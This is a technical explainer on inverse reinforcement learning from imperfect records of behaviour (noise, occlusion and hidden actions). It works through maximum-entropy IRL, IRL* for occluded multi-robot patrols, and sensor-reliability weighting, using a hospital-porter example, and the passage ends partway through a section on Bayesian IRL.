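# Inverse reinforcement learning when the expert's behaviour is seen through noise, only in part, or with actions hidden

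## What an observer must infer when the record of behaviour is imperfect

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the problem of inferring an agent's objective from a record of what it did. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer supplies a reward function, a rule that gives each state and action a number, and an algorithm searches for behaviour that earns a high total. In IRL, an observer starts with the recorded behaviour and looks for a reward function that would explain it.

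The computer scientist Stuart Russell posed the problem in 1998. According to Adams, Cody and Beling (2022), in *A survey of inverse reinforcement learning*, he listed three things the observer needs: the agent's behaviour over time and in varying circumstances, measurements of the information that reached the agent, and a model of the environment. Most later methods assume that the observer sees every step of the behaviour perfectly, and Arora and Doshi (2018) include this assumption in their basic definition in *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Real sensors, however, make errors, have limited range, and are blocked when people walk in front of them.

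### From behaviour to reward

Suppose a hospital porter pushes a trolley from a ward to the X-ray department many times a week. A robot will share the work, and it watches him because its builders want it to choose routes as he does. The porter is the demonstrator (also called the "expert") and the robot is the observer (or "learner").

The usual model of such a task is the Markov decision process, or MDP. It consists of a set of states S (the junction where the porter stands), a set of actions A (the corridor he takes next), a transition function T(s′|s, a) giving the probability of each next state, a reward function R, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. A policy π is a rule that picks an action in every state, or gives each action a probability. Its value from a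 starting state is the expected discounted total of reward:

V^π(s₀) = E[ R(s₀, a₀) + γ R(s₁, a₁) + γ² R(s₂, a₂) + … ]

An optimal policy is one with the highest value from every state.

A large building has too many junctions to set a separate reward for each. The common shortcut is to describe each step by a few features, measurable properties on which the reward may depend, and to make the reward a weighted sum of them: R(s, a) = θ·f(s, a). Suppose the porter loses 1 for each corridor he walks and 2 more if it is crowded, so θ = (−1, −2). The short way to X-ray has four corridors, two of them crowded, and the long way has six, all quiet. If we ignore the discount because the trip is brief, the short way totals −8 and the long way −6, so he should take the long way.

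The robot has the inverse problem. It knows the building, the possible moves and the features, it sees him walk, and it wants θ.

Too many answers fit. Doubling every weight leaves the better route better. A reward of zero everywhere makes every policy optimal, the porter's included. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, characterised the whole set of reward functions under which a given policy is optimal, and the set contains less obvious members than these. Rawat and Rust (2026), whose survey *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* appeared in August, give the general form of one large family. Choose any function h that assigns a number to each state, and replace the reward by

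R′(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ E[h(s′)] − h(s).

In the hospital, this amounts to paying the porter a bonus when he arrives at each junction and taking the same bonus back when he leaves. Over a whole trip the payments cancel except at the ends, so the total reward for every route from the ward to X-ray changes by the same amount, and an observer cannot tell from his behaviour that the bonuses exist. Some theorists have stopped trying to choose a single reward. Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli, in *Offline Inverse RL*, work on estimating the entire set of feasible rewards and leave the choice among them for later.

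Adams and colleagues argue that the robot should infer the reward rather than copy the policy, because a policy is tied to the environment in which the observer learned it, while a reward can yield a new policy after the environment changes. If the hospital opens a lift, the robot can plan again with the old θ. However, Rawat and Rust note that two rewards that produce the same behaviour in one environment can produce different behaviour in another, so ambiguity that did no harm before the lift opened may matter afterwards.

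All this makes it awkward to say how well an inference has gone. Comparing the inferred reward with the true one, number by number, would punish a harmless doubling. Comparing policies by counting the states where they disagree has the opposite fault, since a single wrong turn in the wrong place can ruin a task. Arora and Doshi therefore recommend the inverse learning error, the difference in value between the demonstrator's policy π_E and the policy π̂_E that the observer derives from its inferred reward, with the true reward scoring both:

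ILE = ‖ V^(π_E) − V^(π̂_E) ‖

A robot that has doubled every weight still takes the long way, so its error is 0. A robot that has underrated crowds takes the short way and collects −8, while a porter who always went the long way would collect −6, so its error is 2. This measure suits IRL because, as Abbeel and Ng (2004) showed in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, an observer may perform nearly as well as the demonstrator without ever recovering his reward function. But computing it requires knowing the true reward, which in practice limits it to simulations and laboratory tasks where the experimenters wrote the reward themselves. A low error there is only indirect evidence about a porter whose reward nobody wrote.

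### Maximum-entropy IRL and the count it depends on

An observer that must act still needs to choose one θ, and it must allow for a demonstrator who sometimes takes the worse route, which a strictly optimal agent never would. In *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) dealt with both problems in one method, and much of the work on imperfect records builds on it.

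They start from paths. Write ζ for a complete path and f_ζ for its feature counts, the sum of the features along it. From m recorded paths the observer computes the average count f̃. Many probability distributions over paths would reproduce f̃ on average. Among them, Ziebart and colleagues choose the one with the greatest entropy, −Σ P(ζ) log P(ζ), on the ground that any other would express preferences among paths for which the counts give no warrant. Attach a multiplier to each constraint (θ for the feature counts, λ for the requirement that the probabilities sum to one), differentiate with respect to P(ζ), and set the result to zero:

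−log P(ζ) − 1 + θ·f_ζ + λ = 0

Solving for P(ζ) gives

P(ζ|θ) = exp(θ·f_ζ) / Z(θ),

where Z(θ) adds up exp(θ·f_ζ) over all paths. A path's probability grows exponentially with its total reward, and paths of equal reward are equally likely. The multipliers have turned out to be the reward weights. The all-zero reward, which explained everything a moment ago, now predicts that the porter picks among routes at random, and the record can refute it.

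To fit θ, the observer maximises the average log-probability of the recorded paths, L(θ) = θ·f̃ − log Z(θ). The derivative of log Z is the feature count that the model expects, so

∇L(θ) = f̃ − Σ_ζ P(ζ|θ) f_ζ.

The gradient is the recorded counts minus the expected counts. The crowd weight moves down if the porter meets fewer crowds than the model predicts, and up if he meets more. The search stops when the two counts agree. Listing every path would take far too long in a real building, so the algorithm works backwards from the destination to get the probability of each action at each state, then forwards from the start to get the expected number of visits to each state. It then multiplies the visits by the features.

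That derivation is exact when actions have deterministic outcomes. When outcomes are random, Ziebart and colleagues multiply in the transition probabilities, which gives an approximation that is reasonable if chance has little effect on behaviour. Rawat and Rust point out that entropy over whole paths includes randomness in the environment as well as in the demonstrator's choices, which biases the model towards risk-seeking. Maximum causal entropy, a successor from 2010, counts only the randomness in the choices. Its gradient is also the recorded counts minus the expected counts, so it depends on the record in the same way.

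The hospital example shows how strong that dependence is. Suppose the porter takes the long way on 88 of 100 trips and the short way on the other 12. Under the model, the probability of the long way divided by that of the short way is exp(2θ₁ − 2θ₂), where θ₁ is the corridor weight and θ₂ is the crowd weight. Setting this ratio to 88/12 gives θ₁ − θ₂ ≈ 1. The true weights, (−1, −2), satisfy this, but so do (−3, −4), because choices between these two routes determine only the difference between the weights. If the robot fixes the corridor weight at −1 to set the scale, it infers a crowd weight of about −2, which is correct.

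If a fire door always hides one of the two crowded corridors on the short way from the robot, the average crowd count in the record falls from 0.24 a trip to 0.12. The robot still computes expected counts over complete routes, so it can match 0.12 only by supposing that the porter goes the short way on 6 trips in 100. It then infers a crowd weight of about −2.4, which overstates his dislike of crowds. If the robot matches the number of corridors instead, it understates his dislike. The missing corridors make his trips look shorter, so 18 in 100 appear to go the short way, and the inferred crowd weight is about −1.8. No pair of weights matches both counts, because the number of corridors plus the number of crowded ones is six on either complete route but averages 5.76 in this record. The gradient can therefore never reach zero.

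Ziebart and colleagues had to work from an imperfect record in the paper that introduced the method. To learn the route preferences of Pittsburgh taxi drivers, they collected sparse GPS readings from 25 drivers over 12 weeks, covering more than 100,000 miles. They fitted the readings to a road network of over 300,000 segments using a particle filter, which follows many candidate positions and keeps those that agree with the readings. They then cut the traces into about 13,000 trips and discarded roughly 30% as too short, too cyclic or too noisy. On withheld trips, the fitted model's most likely route shared 78.79% of its distance with the route actually driven, compared with 72.38% for a model that assumed drivers took the fastest route.

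The result was impressive for 2008, but it covers only clean trips. The test trips came from the same 70% as the training trips, so the comparison cannot show how discarding the rest affected the weights. If readings fail more often on some kinds of road than on others, dropping the noisy trips also removes evidence about those roads. After cleaning, the gradient calculation made no allowance for errors in the repaired routes.

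### Four defects in a record

Records fail in other ways besides the fire door example, and the remedy depends on which term in "recorded minus expected" the failure affects.

Noise is the most familiar imperfection. The observer has a reading for every step, but some readings are wrong. The tracker may put the porter in the neighbouring corridor, or mistake a left turn for a right. In general, such errors do not cancel out with more data. Suppose the robot confuses the two routes on one trip in ten, in either direction. It misreads about one of the 12 short trips and about nine of the 88 long ones, so roughly 20 trips appear to have gone the short way, and the inferred crowd weight weakens from −2 to about −1.7. Ten thousand more trips would only narrow the robot's estimate around the wrong value. An observation model, which gives the probability of each sensor reading given the true state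 and action, would help because it lets the observer account for its error rate.

Features that are visible only briefly and from nearby cause a subtler problem. Unlike corridors, crowds move, and a robot following the porter can measure only the crowd within a few metres of it at that moment. Even with a perfect record of his movements, the robot may be unable to compute the gradient, because the expected counts range over every route he could have taken. If he chose the long way one morning, the robot needs to know how crowded the short way was, but it was not there to measure it. His choice is evidence that he avoids crowds if the short way was packed, but not if it was empty.

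Occlusion means that some steps are missing entirely from the record because the observer could not see them. The arithmetic above shows how this affects the recorded counts. The effect is worse when the hidden places differ from the visible ones, as they did in that example. If the fire door had hidden an average sample of the building, the robot could have scaled up its counts and lost only precision.

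The last defect is that the observer never records one component of an action. In Arora and Doshi's example, a person picking fruit beside a robot co-worker uses different force on ripe and unripe fruit, and the robot sees the hand but not the force. An occluded corridor may come into view on another day, but grip force never does, so further observation cannot supply a complete example to learn from. Any feature that depends on force is missing from f̃. Leaving it out of the model is the same as giving it a weight of zero, and the fit will shift its influence onto whatever visible feature is correlated with it. If the porter avoids one route because its ramp makes him push hard, and that route is also the crowded one, the robot will attribute his avoidance entirely to the crowd.

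Arora and Doshi formally define the general problem, which they call IRL with imperfect perception. As in ordinary IRL, the observer knows the demonstrator's MDP except for the reward. However, the recorded trajectories contain only observed states and actions, written Obs(S) and Obs(A). Some state-action pairs are missing or differ from what the demonstrator did. The task is still to find the reward function that best explains the behaviour.

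Noisy readings and occlusion fit this definition, and hidden grip force fits loosely, as a state-action pair with one half missing. The crowd on the route not taken does not fit, because Arora and Doshi treat a feature as a known function of state and action, so anyone who knows the state and action also knows the feature. They define incomplete features separately, but that definition concerns an observer who does not know which properties matter to the demonstrator. The robot behind the porter knows that crowds matter but lacks the measurements.

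### Whose view is limited

In all four cases the observer's view is imperfect, while the demonstrator may know exactly where he is and what he is doing. The demonstrator's own view can also be limited. The porter may turn into a packed corridor because he cannot see round the corner. A robot that assumes he knew the corridor was packed will conclude that crowds do not bother him, even if its recording of his behaviour is flawless.

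The two situations call for different models. When the demonstrator is uncertain, the observer has to represent his beliefs, usually by treating him as solving a partially observable MDP, in which he acts on a probability distribution over states because he does not know the state itself. Solving such problems exactly takes a great deal of computation, and Arora and Doshi note that this makes the approach hard to scale. When only the observer is uncertain, the demonstrator's decision problem stays an ordinary MDP, and the observer has the extra work of connecting it to the readings. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (Osa, Pajarinen and colleagues, 2018) likewise discusses partially observable settings separately from differences between what expert and learner can observe. Most methods for imperfect records assume a well-informed demonstrator, which is most doubtful for features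 visible only nearby, since the porter's eyes have a limited range too. Russell's request for measurements of the information that reached the agent is therefore relevant here.

Rawat and Rust explain that in economists' long-standing models of sequential choice, each person acts optimally on everything he sees, including some things the researcher does not see, so his choices look random only to the researcher. Under a particular assumption about how the unseen part is distributed, the resulting choice probabilities have exactly the form that maximum causal entropy gives. The porter's 12 trips by the short way therefore have at least two possible explanations, and the fitted probabilities are the same under both. He may have been careless on those days, or he may have had reasons the robot did not see.

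Inferring objectives from behaviour matters to AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue what people want, because designers often cannot write the objective down. Rawat and Rust give the example of training a robot to clean a table or scramble an egg. They also describe a route-preference model with 360 million parameters fitted to 110 million Google Maps trips, so this kind of inference is already used outside the laboratory. If a faulty record leads a capable system to infer the wrong objective, the system will pursue it as efficiently as it would have pursued the intended one.

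Researchers have proposed four ways for the observer to handle an imperfect record. It can fit the reward only to the steps it clearly saw, leaving the hidden corridor out of both the expected and the recorded counts. It can keep every reading and weight each by its reliability. When the record lacks features of the surroundings that the demonstrator could see, the observer can reconstruct them, for example by estimating the crowd in one place from measurements taken nearby. Or it can treat the hidden actions and states as latent variables, which the model includes but the record does not, and average over their possible values. Researchers disagree about whether filling in hidden steps is worth the extra computation, whether an observer can distinguish its own sensor's error from the demonstrator's mistake, and what no method can recover from an incomplete record, however long the observer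 watches.

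## First view: use only the steps that were clearly seen

An observer that leaves hidden steps out of its calculation doesn't have to guess what happened in them, so a wrong guess can't distort the inferred reward. If the porter disappears behind the fire door for a minute, the robot leaves that minute out. It also needs no observation model, because it keeps only the steps it saw clearly, and the calculation stays close to ordinary IRL. Bogert (2016), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Applications*, adds that the running time does not depend on how much is hidden. If a method instead averages over every way of filling a gap, the number of possibilities multiplies with each missing step.

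Bogert warns against deleting a hidden place from the map, as opposed to only leaving it out of the comparison, because the demonstrator may gain or lose reward there or may have to pass through it. In the fire-door example, ignoring the gap moved the inferred crowd weight from −2 to −2.4. If the robot instead deletes the hidden corridor from the short way, as if passing through it carried no penalty, the short way has three corridors, only one of them crowded. The porter still avoids the short way on 88 trips in 100, so the crowd weight has to fall to about −5 to explain his choices. Deletion therefore distorts the estimate more than ignoring the gap does.

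It is better to keep the corridor on the map, let the model plan routes through it, and leave it out only when comparing counts. A short trip then adds three visible corridors, one of them crowded, to both the expected and the recorded counts. The record averages 5.64 corridors a trip, 0.12 of them crowded, and both figures now correspond to 12 short trips in 100. The robot recovers the crowd weight of −2.

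### How IRL* works

Bogert and Doshi (2014), in *Multi-Robot Inverse Reinforcement Learning under Occlusion with Interactions*, built this idea into a method for robots. The version for a single demonstrator is called IRL*. It starts from a variant of maximum-entropy IRL that assigns probabilities to policies instead of paths. Write μ_π(s) for the expected number of visits to state s under policy π, with later visits discounted. The ordinary matching condition requires, for every feature k,

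Σ_π P(π) Σ_{s∈S} μ_π(s) f_k(s, π(s)) = f̃_k.

The left side is the expected count of feature k, also called its feature expectation, and the right side is the recorded count. IRL* changes only the range of the inner sum, which covers Obs(S), the states the observer can see, instead of all of S. The right side stays the same because it never included hidden steps. The visits μ_π(s) still come from following the policy through the whole building, and the reward in hidden states still affects which policies are likely.

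Summing over every policy is impossible in practice because the number of policies is the number of actions raised to the power of the number of states. Bogert and Doshi therefore consider only the best policy for the current weights. For each observed step, they compute Q(s, a) − V(s), the value of the action the demonstrator took minus the value of the best action. The difference is zero if the candidate policy would have chosen the same action, and negative if the demonstrator's action looks like a mistake. They look for weights that keep both these shortfalls and the mismatch in visible counts small.

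IRL* differs from ordinary IRL in how it searches for those weights. The gradient is unreliable when some features occur in hidden states, so Bogert and Doshi use the Nelder–Mead method, which keeps a small set of trial weight vectors, compares how well they fit, and moves the set towards better ones without computing a gradient. The method slows down as the number of weights grows. The problem is also no longer convex, so the search can settle on weights that are only locally best. Several rewards may explain the visible steps equally well but imply different behaviour behind the fire door.

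Bogert tested IRL* on random MDPs with six states and four actions, giving it ten recorded paths of ten steps each and hiding between none and all of the states. Inverse learning error rose smoothly as more states were hidden, and the learned policies remained accurate under mild occlusion. But random problems are the easy case, because their hidden states are on average no different from the visible ones.

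### Predicting two patrols from a doorway

Bogert and Doshi's main test is harder. Two small wheeled robots patrol the hallways of a building. A third robot, the observer, watches from a side room through an open door and has to reach a goal without either patroller spotting it. A patroller spots the observer if it is facing the observer and the two are within roughly three cells of each other.

Each patroller's state is its cell and its heading. It can move forward, stop, turn left, turn right or turn around, and any action fails a third of the time. In the smaller of two buildings, the reward has one feature for moving to a new cell and a separate feature for turning around at each location. The larger building adds features for entering, occupying and leaving rooms. The true weights reward moving along the hallways and turning around at their ends.

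After watching the patrollers for a while, the observer infers each one's weights, works out its policy, and simulates both robots forward from where it last saw them. It then plans a route that should keep it out of their view at every step, and waits for the right moment to set out. The plan can fail if the observer wrongly predicts how the patrollers behave in stretches of hallway it has never seen.

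When the patrollers meet head-on in a narrow hallway, each has to depart from its usual behaviour to get past the other. One large MDP covering both robots could represent this, but it would be slow to solve, and its state would be unknown whenever one robot was out of sight. Bogert and Doshi instead give each robot its own small MDP and treat an encounter as a game. Each robot chooses one of five moves, and the payoffs are highest when the pair of moves lets them pass. Five pairs let them pass: both robots sidestep, or either one sidesteps while the other stops or turns around. These pairs are Nash equilibria, meaning that neither robot could do better by changing only its own move.

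If the observer sees an encounter, it uses the pair of moves it saw. If the encounter is hidden, it simulates the patrols under each equilibrium e and weights the equilibrium by how well the result fits the visible record:

ω_e ∝ exp( −Σ_{s∈Obs(S)} |μ_e(s) − μ̂(s)| ),

where μ_e(s) is the number of simulated visits to state s and μ̂(s) the number recorded. This stretches the principle of inventing nothing, since the observer now has a theory of what happened out of sight. The theory is also fairly loose. When Bogert tracked the weights during fitting, he expected them to converge on one equilibrium, but most runs ended with two or three still sharing nearly all the weight, however much of the building was visible.

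Even so, accuracy depended heavily on modelling the encounters. Bogert and Doshi measured the share of states in which the inferred behaviour matched the patrollers' actual behaviour, averaging 200 simulated runs for each level of visibility in the smaller building and 400 in the larger. When the model included the game, accuracy rose as more of the building became visible. Without the game, accuracy gradually fell, because a wider view recorded more encounters that two separate reward functions could not explain. It was no better with everything visible than with 10% visible.

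The observer never reached the goal unseen more than 60% of the time overall, which reflects the difficulty of the task as well as the quality of the inference. After about 350 seconds of watching, it succeeded as often as an observer that knew the patrollers' true policies. With real robots and about 10% of the hallway visible, the success rate also rose to about 60% as watching time increased. The difference from simulation was not statistically significant, but with ten physical runs per setting, only a large difference would have reached significance.

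That is a good result for such a narrow view, but the patrols were unusually easy to extrapolate because both robots repeated a simple cycle past the doorway, and the observer knew their possible moves and the features of their rewards. A porter with twenty different errands would reveal much less each time he passed. *I2RL* (Arora, Doshi and Banerjee, 2021) later used a multi-robot patrol to test a method that updates its inference as observations arrive.

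### When the observer does not know how the demonstrator moves

In the first patrol experiments the observer knew how often actions failed. A real observer may not, and it cannot simply count failures if it never sees some of the places where they occur. Bogert and Doshi (2015), in *Multi-Robot Inverse Reinforcement Learning Under Occlusion with State Transition Estimation*, relaxed this assumption. They suppose that the observer knows the intended result of each action, written ψ(s, a), but not the probability of achieving it. They then build that probability from components that many actions share:

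T(s, a, ψ(s, a)) ≈ Π Pr(τ),

where the product runs over the components τ that the action needs. For the patrollers these are the left wheel, the right wheel, navigation and a floor that does not slip. Moving forward needs all four. A left turn needs everything except the left wheel, and a right turn everything except the right wheel.

Suppose the observer sees left turns succeed 90% of the time and forward moves 72%. Forward moves need the same components as left turns, plus the left wheel, so that wheel must work 0.72/0.90, or 80%, of the time. The patroller uses the same wheel in the hidden hallways, so the observer can estimate how often its moves succeed there. When the visible actions leave several combinations of component probabilities possible, Bogert and Doshi choose the one with the greatest entropy. If no visible action uses a component, the observer can only put an upper limit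 on the success rate of actions that need it, by assuming that the component always works.

Bogert tested this by damaging one patroller's left wheel without telling the observer. In simulation, the method correctly gave that wheel a lower probability of working than the right one. (The dissertation lists both wheels as necessary for every action except stopping. If so, the observer could not have learned from any record which wheel was damaged, so the 2015 paper's assignment of wheels to actions fits the result better.) With real robots, the observer succeeded in 6 runs out of 10, compared with 5 when it assumed that actions worked 90% of the time and 4 when it set out at random. With both wheels undamaged, the figures were 5, 4 and 2. In each condition, learning the transitions gained only one run in ten over the 90% assumption, too little to establish a practical advantage.

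The simulated comparison is less decisive than it looks. A competing method, which estimated transitions without shared components, failed in 90% of runs even with everything visible, so occlusion was not its main problem. With occlusion, it found no workable plan in any run, while the other methods ran out of time in fewer than 4% of runs. Sharing components is also risky because it assumes that hidden places resemble visible ones in the relevant respects. If the floor round the corner were wet, for example, the observer would be too confident about how fast the patroller moves there.

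### Features that never come into view

The main objection to using only visible steps is that a reward feature may occur only in hidden places. Suppose the hidden corridor on the porter's short way contains a door with a keypad, which he dislikes enough to count as a loss of 1. The keypad appears in neither the recorded counts nor the restricted expected counts, because both exclude the corridor. Its part of the gradient is therefore 0 − 0 = 0 whatever weight the model gives it, and a search that follows the gradient will leave that weight at its starting value.

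The crowd weight then absorbs the effect of the missing feature, as it did with the ramp that made the porter push hard. With the keypad, the short way totals −9 and the long way −6, so under the maximum-entropy model the porter takes the short way on only about 5 trips in 100. A robot that starts the keypad weight at 0 can match this rate exactly by setting the crowd weight to −2.5 instead of −2. But it will then avoid crowded corridors that have no keypad more than it should.

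IRL* avoids the mechanical part of this problem because Nelder–Mead does not use the gradient. It tries a different keypad weight, recalculates how often the porter should take the short way, and compares the prediction with what the robot saw in the visible corridors. But a crowd weight of −2.5 with no keypad penalty fits exactly as well as the true weights, −2 for the crowd and −1 for the keypad. To separate the two weights, the robot needs to see the porter choose whether to take a third route that has a crowd but no keypad. That would determine the crowd weight, and any remaining reluctance to take the short way would then determine the keypad weight.

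Visible behaviour can reveal a reward in a hidden state, as in a simulation by Bogert where a drone watches a fugitive cross a grid, heading for a safe sector and avoiding a dangerous one. When foliage hid the column containing both sectors, maximum-entropy IRL with the hidden states removed made large errors, because the two most important features were missing from its data. IRL* did much better. The fugitive's visible moves showed which way it was heading, and a weight on the hidden sector could explain them. Part of the advantage may have another cause, since IRL* also had the lowest error when the whole grid was visible. Bogert attributes that to the recordings, which were only five steps long and often ended before the fugitive reached either sector.

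A second difficulty arises when the drone moves, because the visible area then changes from one recording to the next. IRL* requires Obs(S) to stay fixed, so Bogert could not apply it to that version of the task. If the fire door stood open on half the porter's trips and the robot counted the corridor behind it as visible throughout, the record would again contain too few crowded corridors, and the inferred crowd weight would be about −2.2. Keeping a separate list of visible places for each moment would work if the robot's view followed a known schedule, but what a robot sees when it follows the porter depends on where he goes.

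The observer can still fall back on the places that were visible throughout, and how much it loses by doing so depends on which features occur there. In the first hospital example it lost nothing, because the visible corridors included both quiet and crowded ones. In the larger patrol building, entering a room is the same feature at every door, so the observer can learn about all the doors from one visible doorway. In the smaller building, turning around is a separate feature at each location, and the observer can learn about a hidden turning point only indirectly, for instance from how soon the patroller comes back. The observer knows the map, the features and its own field of view, so before it starts watching, it can check which weights the visible places will give direct evidence about.

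## Second view: weight each observation by its reliability

The second view keeps every reading and gives each one a reliability weight, a number that sets how much it can affect the inference. This view applies when the record has a reading for every step but some readings are wrong, a problem that leaving out hidden steps does not solve. Even a poor reading carries information. For example, a tracker that puts the porter in the right corridor seven times out of ten is useful, provided the robot doesn't treat it as right every time. The hard part is finding something to measure reliability against.

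### A sensor reading as one more feature

In *Activity Forecasting*, Kitani, Ziebart and colleagues (2012) tried to predict where pedestrians in surveillance video would walk. They divide the ground into cells. A state is the pedestrian's position, an action is a velocity, and the reward is a weighted sum of scene features, such as how likely a cell is to be pavement, grass or a parked car. A tracking program estimates the pedestrian's position with some error.

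Kitani and colleagues call their model a hidden-variable Markov decision process, or hMDP. The pedestrian knows his own position s_t at time t and acts on it as in an ordinary MDP, while the observer gets only a noisy reading u_t. They use a Gaussian observation model p(u_t|s_t), so readings close to the true position are likely and distant ones are very unlikely.

Multiplying a path's maximum-entropy probability by the probability of the readings gives the joint probability of the path **s** and the readings **u**:

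p(**s**, **u**; θ) = Π_t p(u_t|s_t) exp(θ·f(s_t)) / Z(θ)

A product of probabilities is the exponential of a sum of logarithms, so the sensor term can move into the exponent beside the reward:

p(**s**, **u**; θ) = exp( Σ_t [ θ·f(s_t) + θ_o log p(u_t|s_t) ] ) / Z(θ)

The two expressions are equal when θ_o = 1. Kitani and colleagues allow other values and fit θ_o along with the reward weights. The logarithm of the sensor probability becomes one more feature with weight θ_o, in effect a bonus for paths that pass close to the readings. With a Gaussian sensor, multiplying the log-probability by θ_o has the same effect on the path as dividing the variance by θ_o. A fitted weight of 0.25 therefore means the tracker's typical error is twice the value used in the observation model.

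Suppose the reward favours route A over route B by 1 in log-odds (the logarithm of the ratio of A's probability to B's), and the detector's reading favours B by 2. If the sensor weight is w, the log-odds of A are 1 − 2w. At w = 0 the robot ignores the detector, and A has a probability of 0.73. At w = 0.5 the reward and the reading cancel, and the probability is 0.50. At w = 1 the probability is 0.27.

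Setting w = 1 gives Bayes' rule, which adds the two log-odds at full strength and is correct if the observation model is correct. A weight below 1 discounts the reading. For example, log-odds of 2 imply that the detector identifies the right route 88% of the time. If it is right only 73% of the time, the log-odds should be 1, so the correct weight is 0.5.

### How the weight is fitted

Kitani and colleagues choose the weights that maximise p(**s**|**u**; θ), the probability of the path given the readings. This requires knowing the path, so they train on demonstrated trajectories with known positions, together with the tracker's output for the same walks.

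Training uses the same backward and forward passes as ordinary maximum-entropy IRL. The backward pass computes

Q(s, a) = r(s; θ) + E[V(s′)],  V(s) = log Σ_a exp Q(s, a),

and gives action a in state s the probability exp(Q(s, a) − V(s)). The gradient ∇L is again the recorded counts minus the expected ones, and the update is θ ← θ exp(λ∇L), where λ is the step size. Because it multiplies each weight by a positive number, a sensor weight that starts above zero can shrink towards zero but never becomes negative.

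For the sensor weight, the recorded count measures how closely the true paths agree with the readings, and the expected count measures how closely the model's paths do. If the true paths stray further from the readings than the model's paths do, the weight falls. Arora and Doshi say this tuning determines the reliability of the observations, but it can do so only because the true paths are available for comparison. The hospital robot would need a set of trips with a record of where the porter was, for example because he scanned a badge at every door. With the tracker's output alone, it could just as easily attribute erratic readings to the porter's movements as to the tracker. Once it has fitted the weights, it can keep them fixed and use them to interpret new trips for which it has only readings.

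### What a single weight cannot correct

One global weight works well for a detector that is overconfident by the same amount everywhere, but badly for one that fails only in certain places. Suppose the detector is right 88% of the time in half of the hospital, as its observation model assumes, but only 50% of the time in the other half because of glass walls. Over the whole building it is right 69% of the time, and the fitted weight is 0.40. When a reading favours B, the robot then gives A a probability of 0.55 in both halves, although it should give 0.27 in the good half and 0.73 in the bad half.

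The sensor term is a feature like any other, so the robot can use a separate term for each half and fit two weights, which here would be 1 and 0. It would need known trips through both halves, and someone would have to suspect that the glass was affecting the readings.

A few very bad readings cause a similar problem. The logarithm of a Gaussian falls with the square of the distance, so a reading that lands on the wrong person counts heavily against the tracker. If 99 readings in 100 have a typical error of one metre and the hundredth is ten metres out, the mean squared error roughly doubles. When the readings are the main evidence about position, the fitted weight drops to about a half for all of them, including the 99 good ones. Osa and colleagues note that Kitani and colleagues used the Gaussian for simplicity. Sensitivity to bad readings is one drawback of that choice.

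Local errors can also distort the reward if they occur where the demonstrator has strong preferences. Suppose the tracker tends to lose people in crowds, so it identifies the porter's route correctly on 90% of his trips by the long, quiet way but only 60% by the short, crowded way. The observation model assumes 90% for both. The robot knows the true route for every training trip, and the porter still goes the long way on 88 trips in 100. If the robot fits the crowd weight and the sensor weight together, it gets a sensor weight of about 0.59 and a crowd weight of about −1.75 instead of the true −2. The readings are biased towards the quiet way, and a single sensor weight can weaken that bias but can't remove it, so the crowd weight shifts to compensate. To avoid this, the robot can fit the reward to the known routes without the readings, then fit the sensor weight.

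### Tests on surveillance video

Kitani and colleagues used 92 videos from the VIRAT surveillance dataset, 56 from one scene and 36 from another, in which people walked up to a car, walked away from one or crossed the scene. They trained on 80% of the data and tested on the rest. An image-labelling program recognised nine kinds of object or surface, each supplying four features. A constant for travel time and three features from the tracker brought the total to 40. The tracker features are versions of its output blurred by different amounts, so in practice the method fits three sensor weights.

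The main measure is the average negative log-probability that a model gives to the pedestrian's actual moves, where lower is better. Given the start and destination but no tracker readings, the model scored 1.594, which corresponds to a typical probability of about 20% for the pedestrian's next move. A maximum-entropy Markov model, which uses only one step of lookahead, scored 1.935 (about 14%). A model based on counts of which way people moved from each cell in training scored 2.152 (about 12%), and a random walk scored 2.197 (about 11%). This is good evidence that the scene features and the planning model help, but the test leaves out the sensor, so it provides no evidence about the sensor weight.

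The relevant test is what Kitani and colleagues call smoothing, where the model estimates the path of a pedestrian whose noisy track it already has. With these readings, the model's score improved slightly, to 1.559, compared with 1.927 for the one-step model with the same readings. The gain is clearer in the average distance error of sampled paths, which the readings reduced from 9.9 to 3.3 pixels on the ground plane in the first scene, but only from 9.0 to 7.3 in the second.

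Smoothing also improved on the trackers' own output. The group's in-house tracker kept only confident detections and left long gaps, and smoothing cut its average error from 52.1 pixels to 1.4. A more elaborate tracker left no gaps but tended to drift off the pedestrian, and its error fell from 19.9 pixels to 5.3. Any sensible way of filling the gaps would have removed some of the in-house tracker's error, and the model also knew where each walk began and ended. Still, the comparison suggests that a few reliable detections can help such a model more than a complete track that drifts.

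In the most realistic test, the model had to infer the destination as readings arrived. For most activities, the error came close to its minimum after about 30% of the track. The weights also transferred reasonably well between scenes. Weights trained on the first scene gave a smoothing error of 6.5 pixels on the second, lower than the 7.3 from weights trained on the second scene itself. Weights trained on the second scene raised the error on the first from 3.3 to 4.9 pixels.

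All this supports combining noisy readings with a model of what pedestrians want. It doesn't show whether *fitting* the sensor weight, θ_o, helped. Kitani and colleagues report neither the fitted value nor a run with θ_o fixed at 1, so plain Bayes' rule might have given just as large an improvement.

### A separate reliability for every action

If one bad reading can lower the weight of 99 good ones, an obvious response is to weight each observation separately. Zheng, Liu and Ni (2014), in *Robust Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sparse Behavior Noise*, did this for recorded actions. They assumed that the record was accurate and that the errors were in the behaviour itself. For instance, a new taxi driver may not know the roads, and a dishonest one may take a detour to increase the fare.

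Their starting point is Bayesian IRL, which computes a probability distribution over reward functions. It gives a recorded action a in state s the probability

P(a|s, α; R) = exp(α Q(s, a)) / Σ_a′ exp(α Q(s, a′)),

where Q(s, a) is the total reward the demonstrator can expect if he takes action a and then behaves optimally. The number α lies between 0 and 1. When α is 0 he picks at random, and his choice reveals nothing about the reward. In the original method of Ramachandran and Amir (2007), α is a single known number. Zheng and colleagues make it a latent variable with a separate value for each recorded action.

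Under the porter's true weights, the long way is better by 2. The probability that he takes the short way is 12% with α = 1 and 45% with α = 0.1, so a recorded short trip is some evidence of low reliability. But if α could take any value, the model could discount every action that fits the weights poorly by setting that action's α to 0. Zheng and colleagues therefore need a prior that makes low reliability possible but unlikely.

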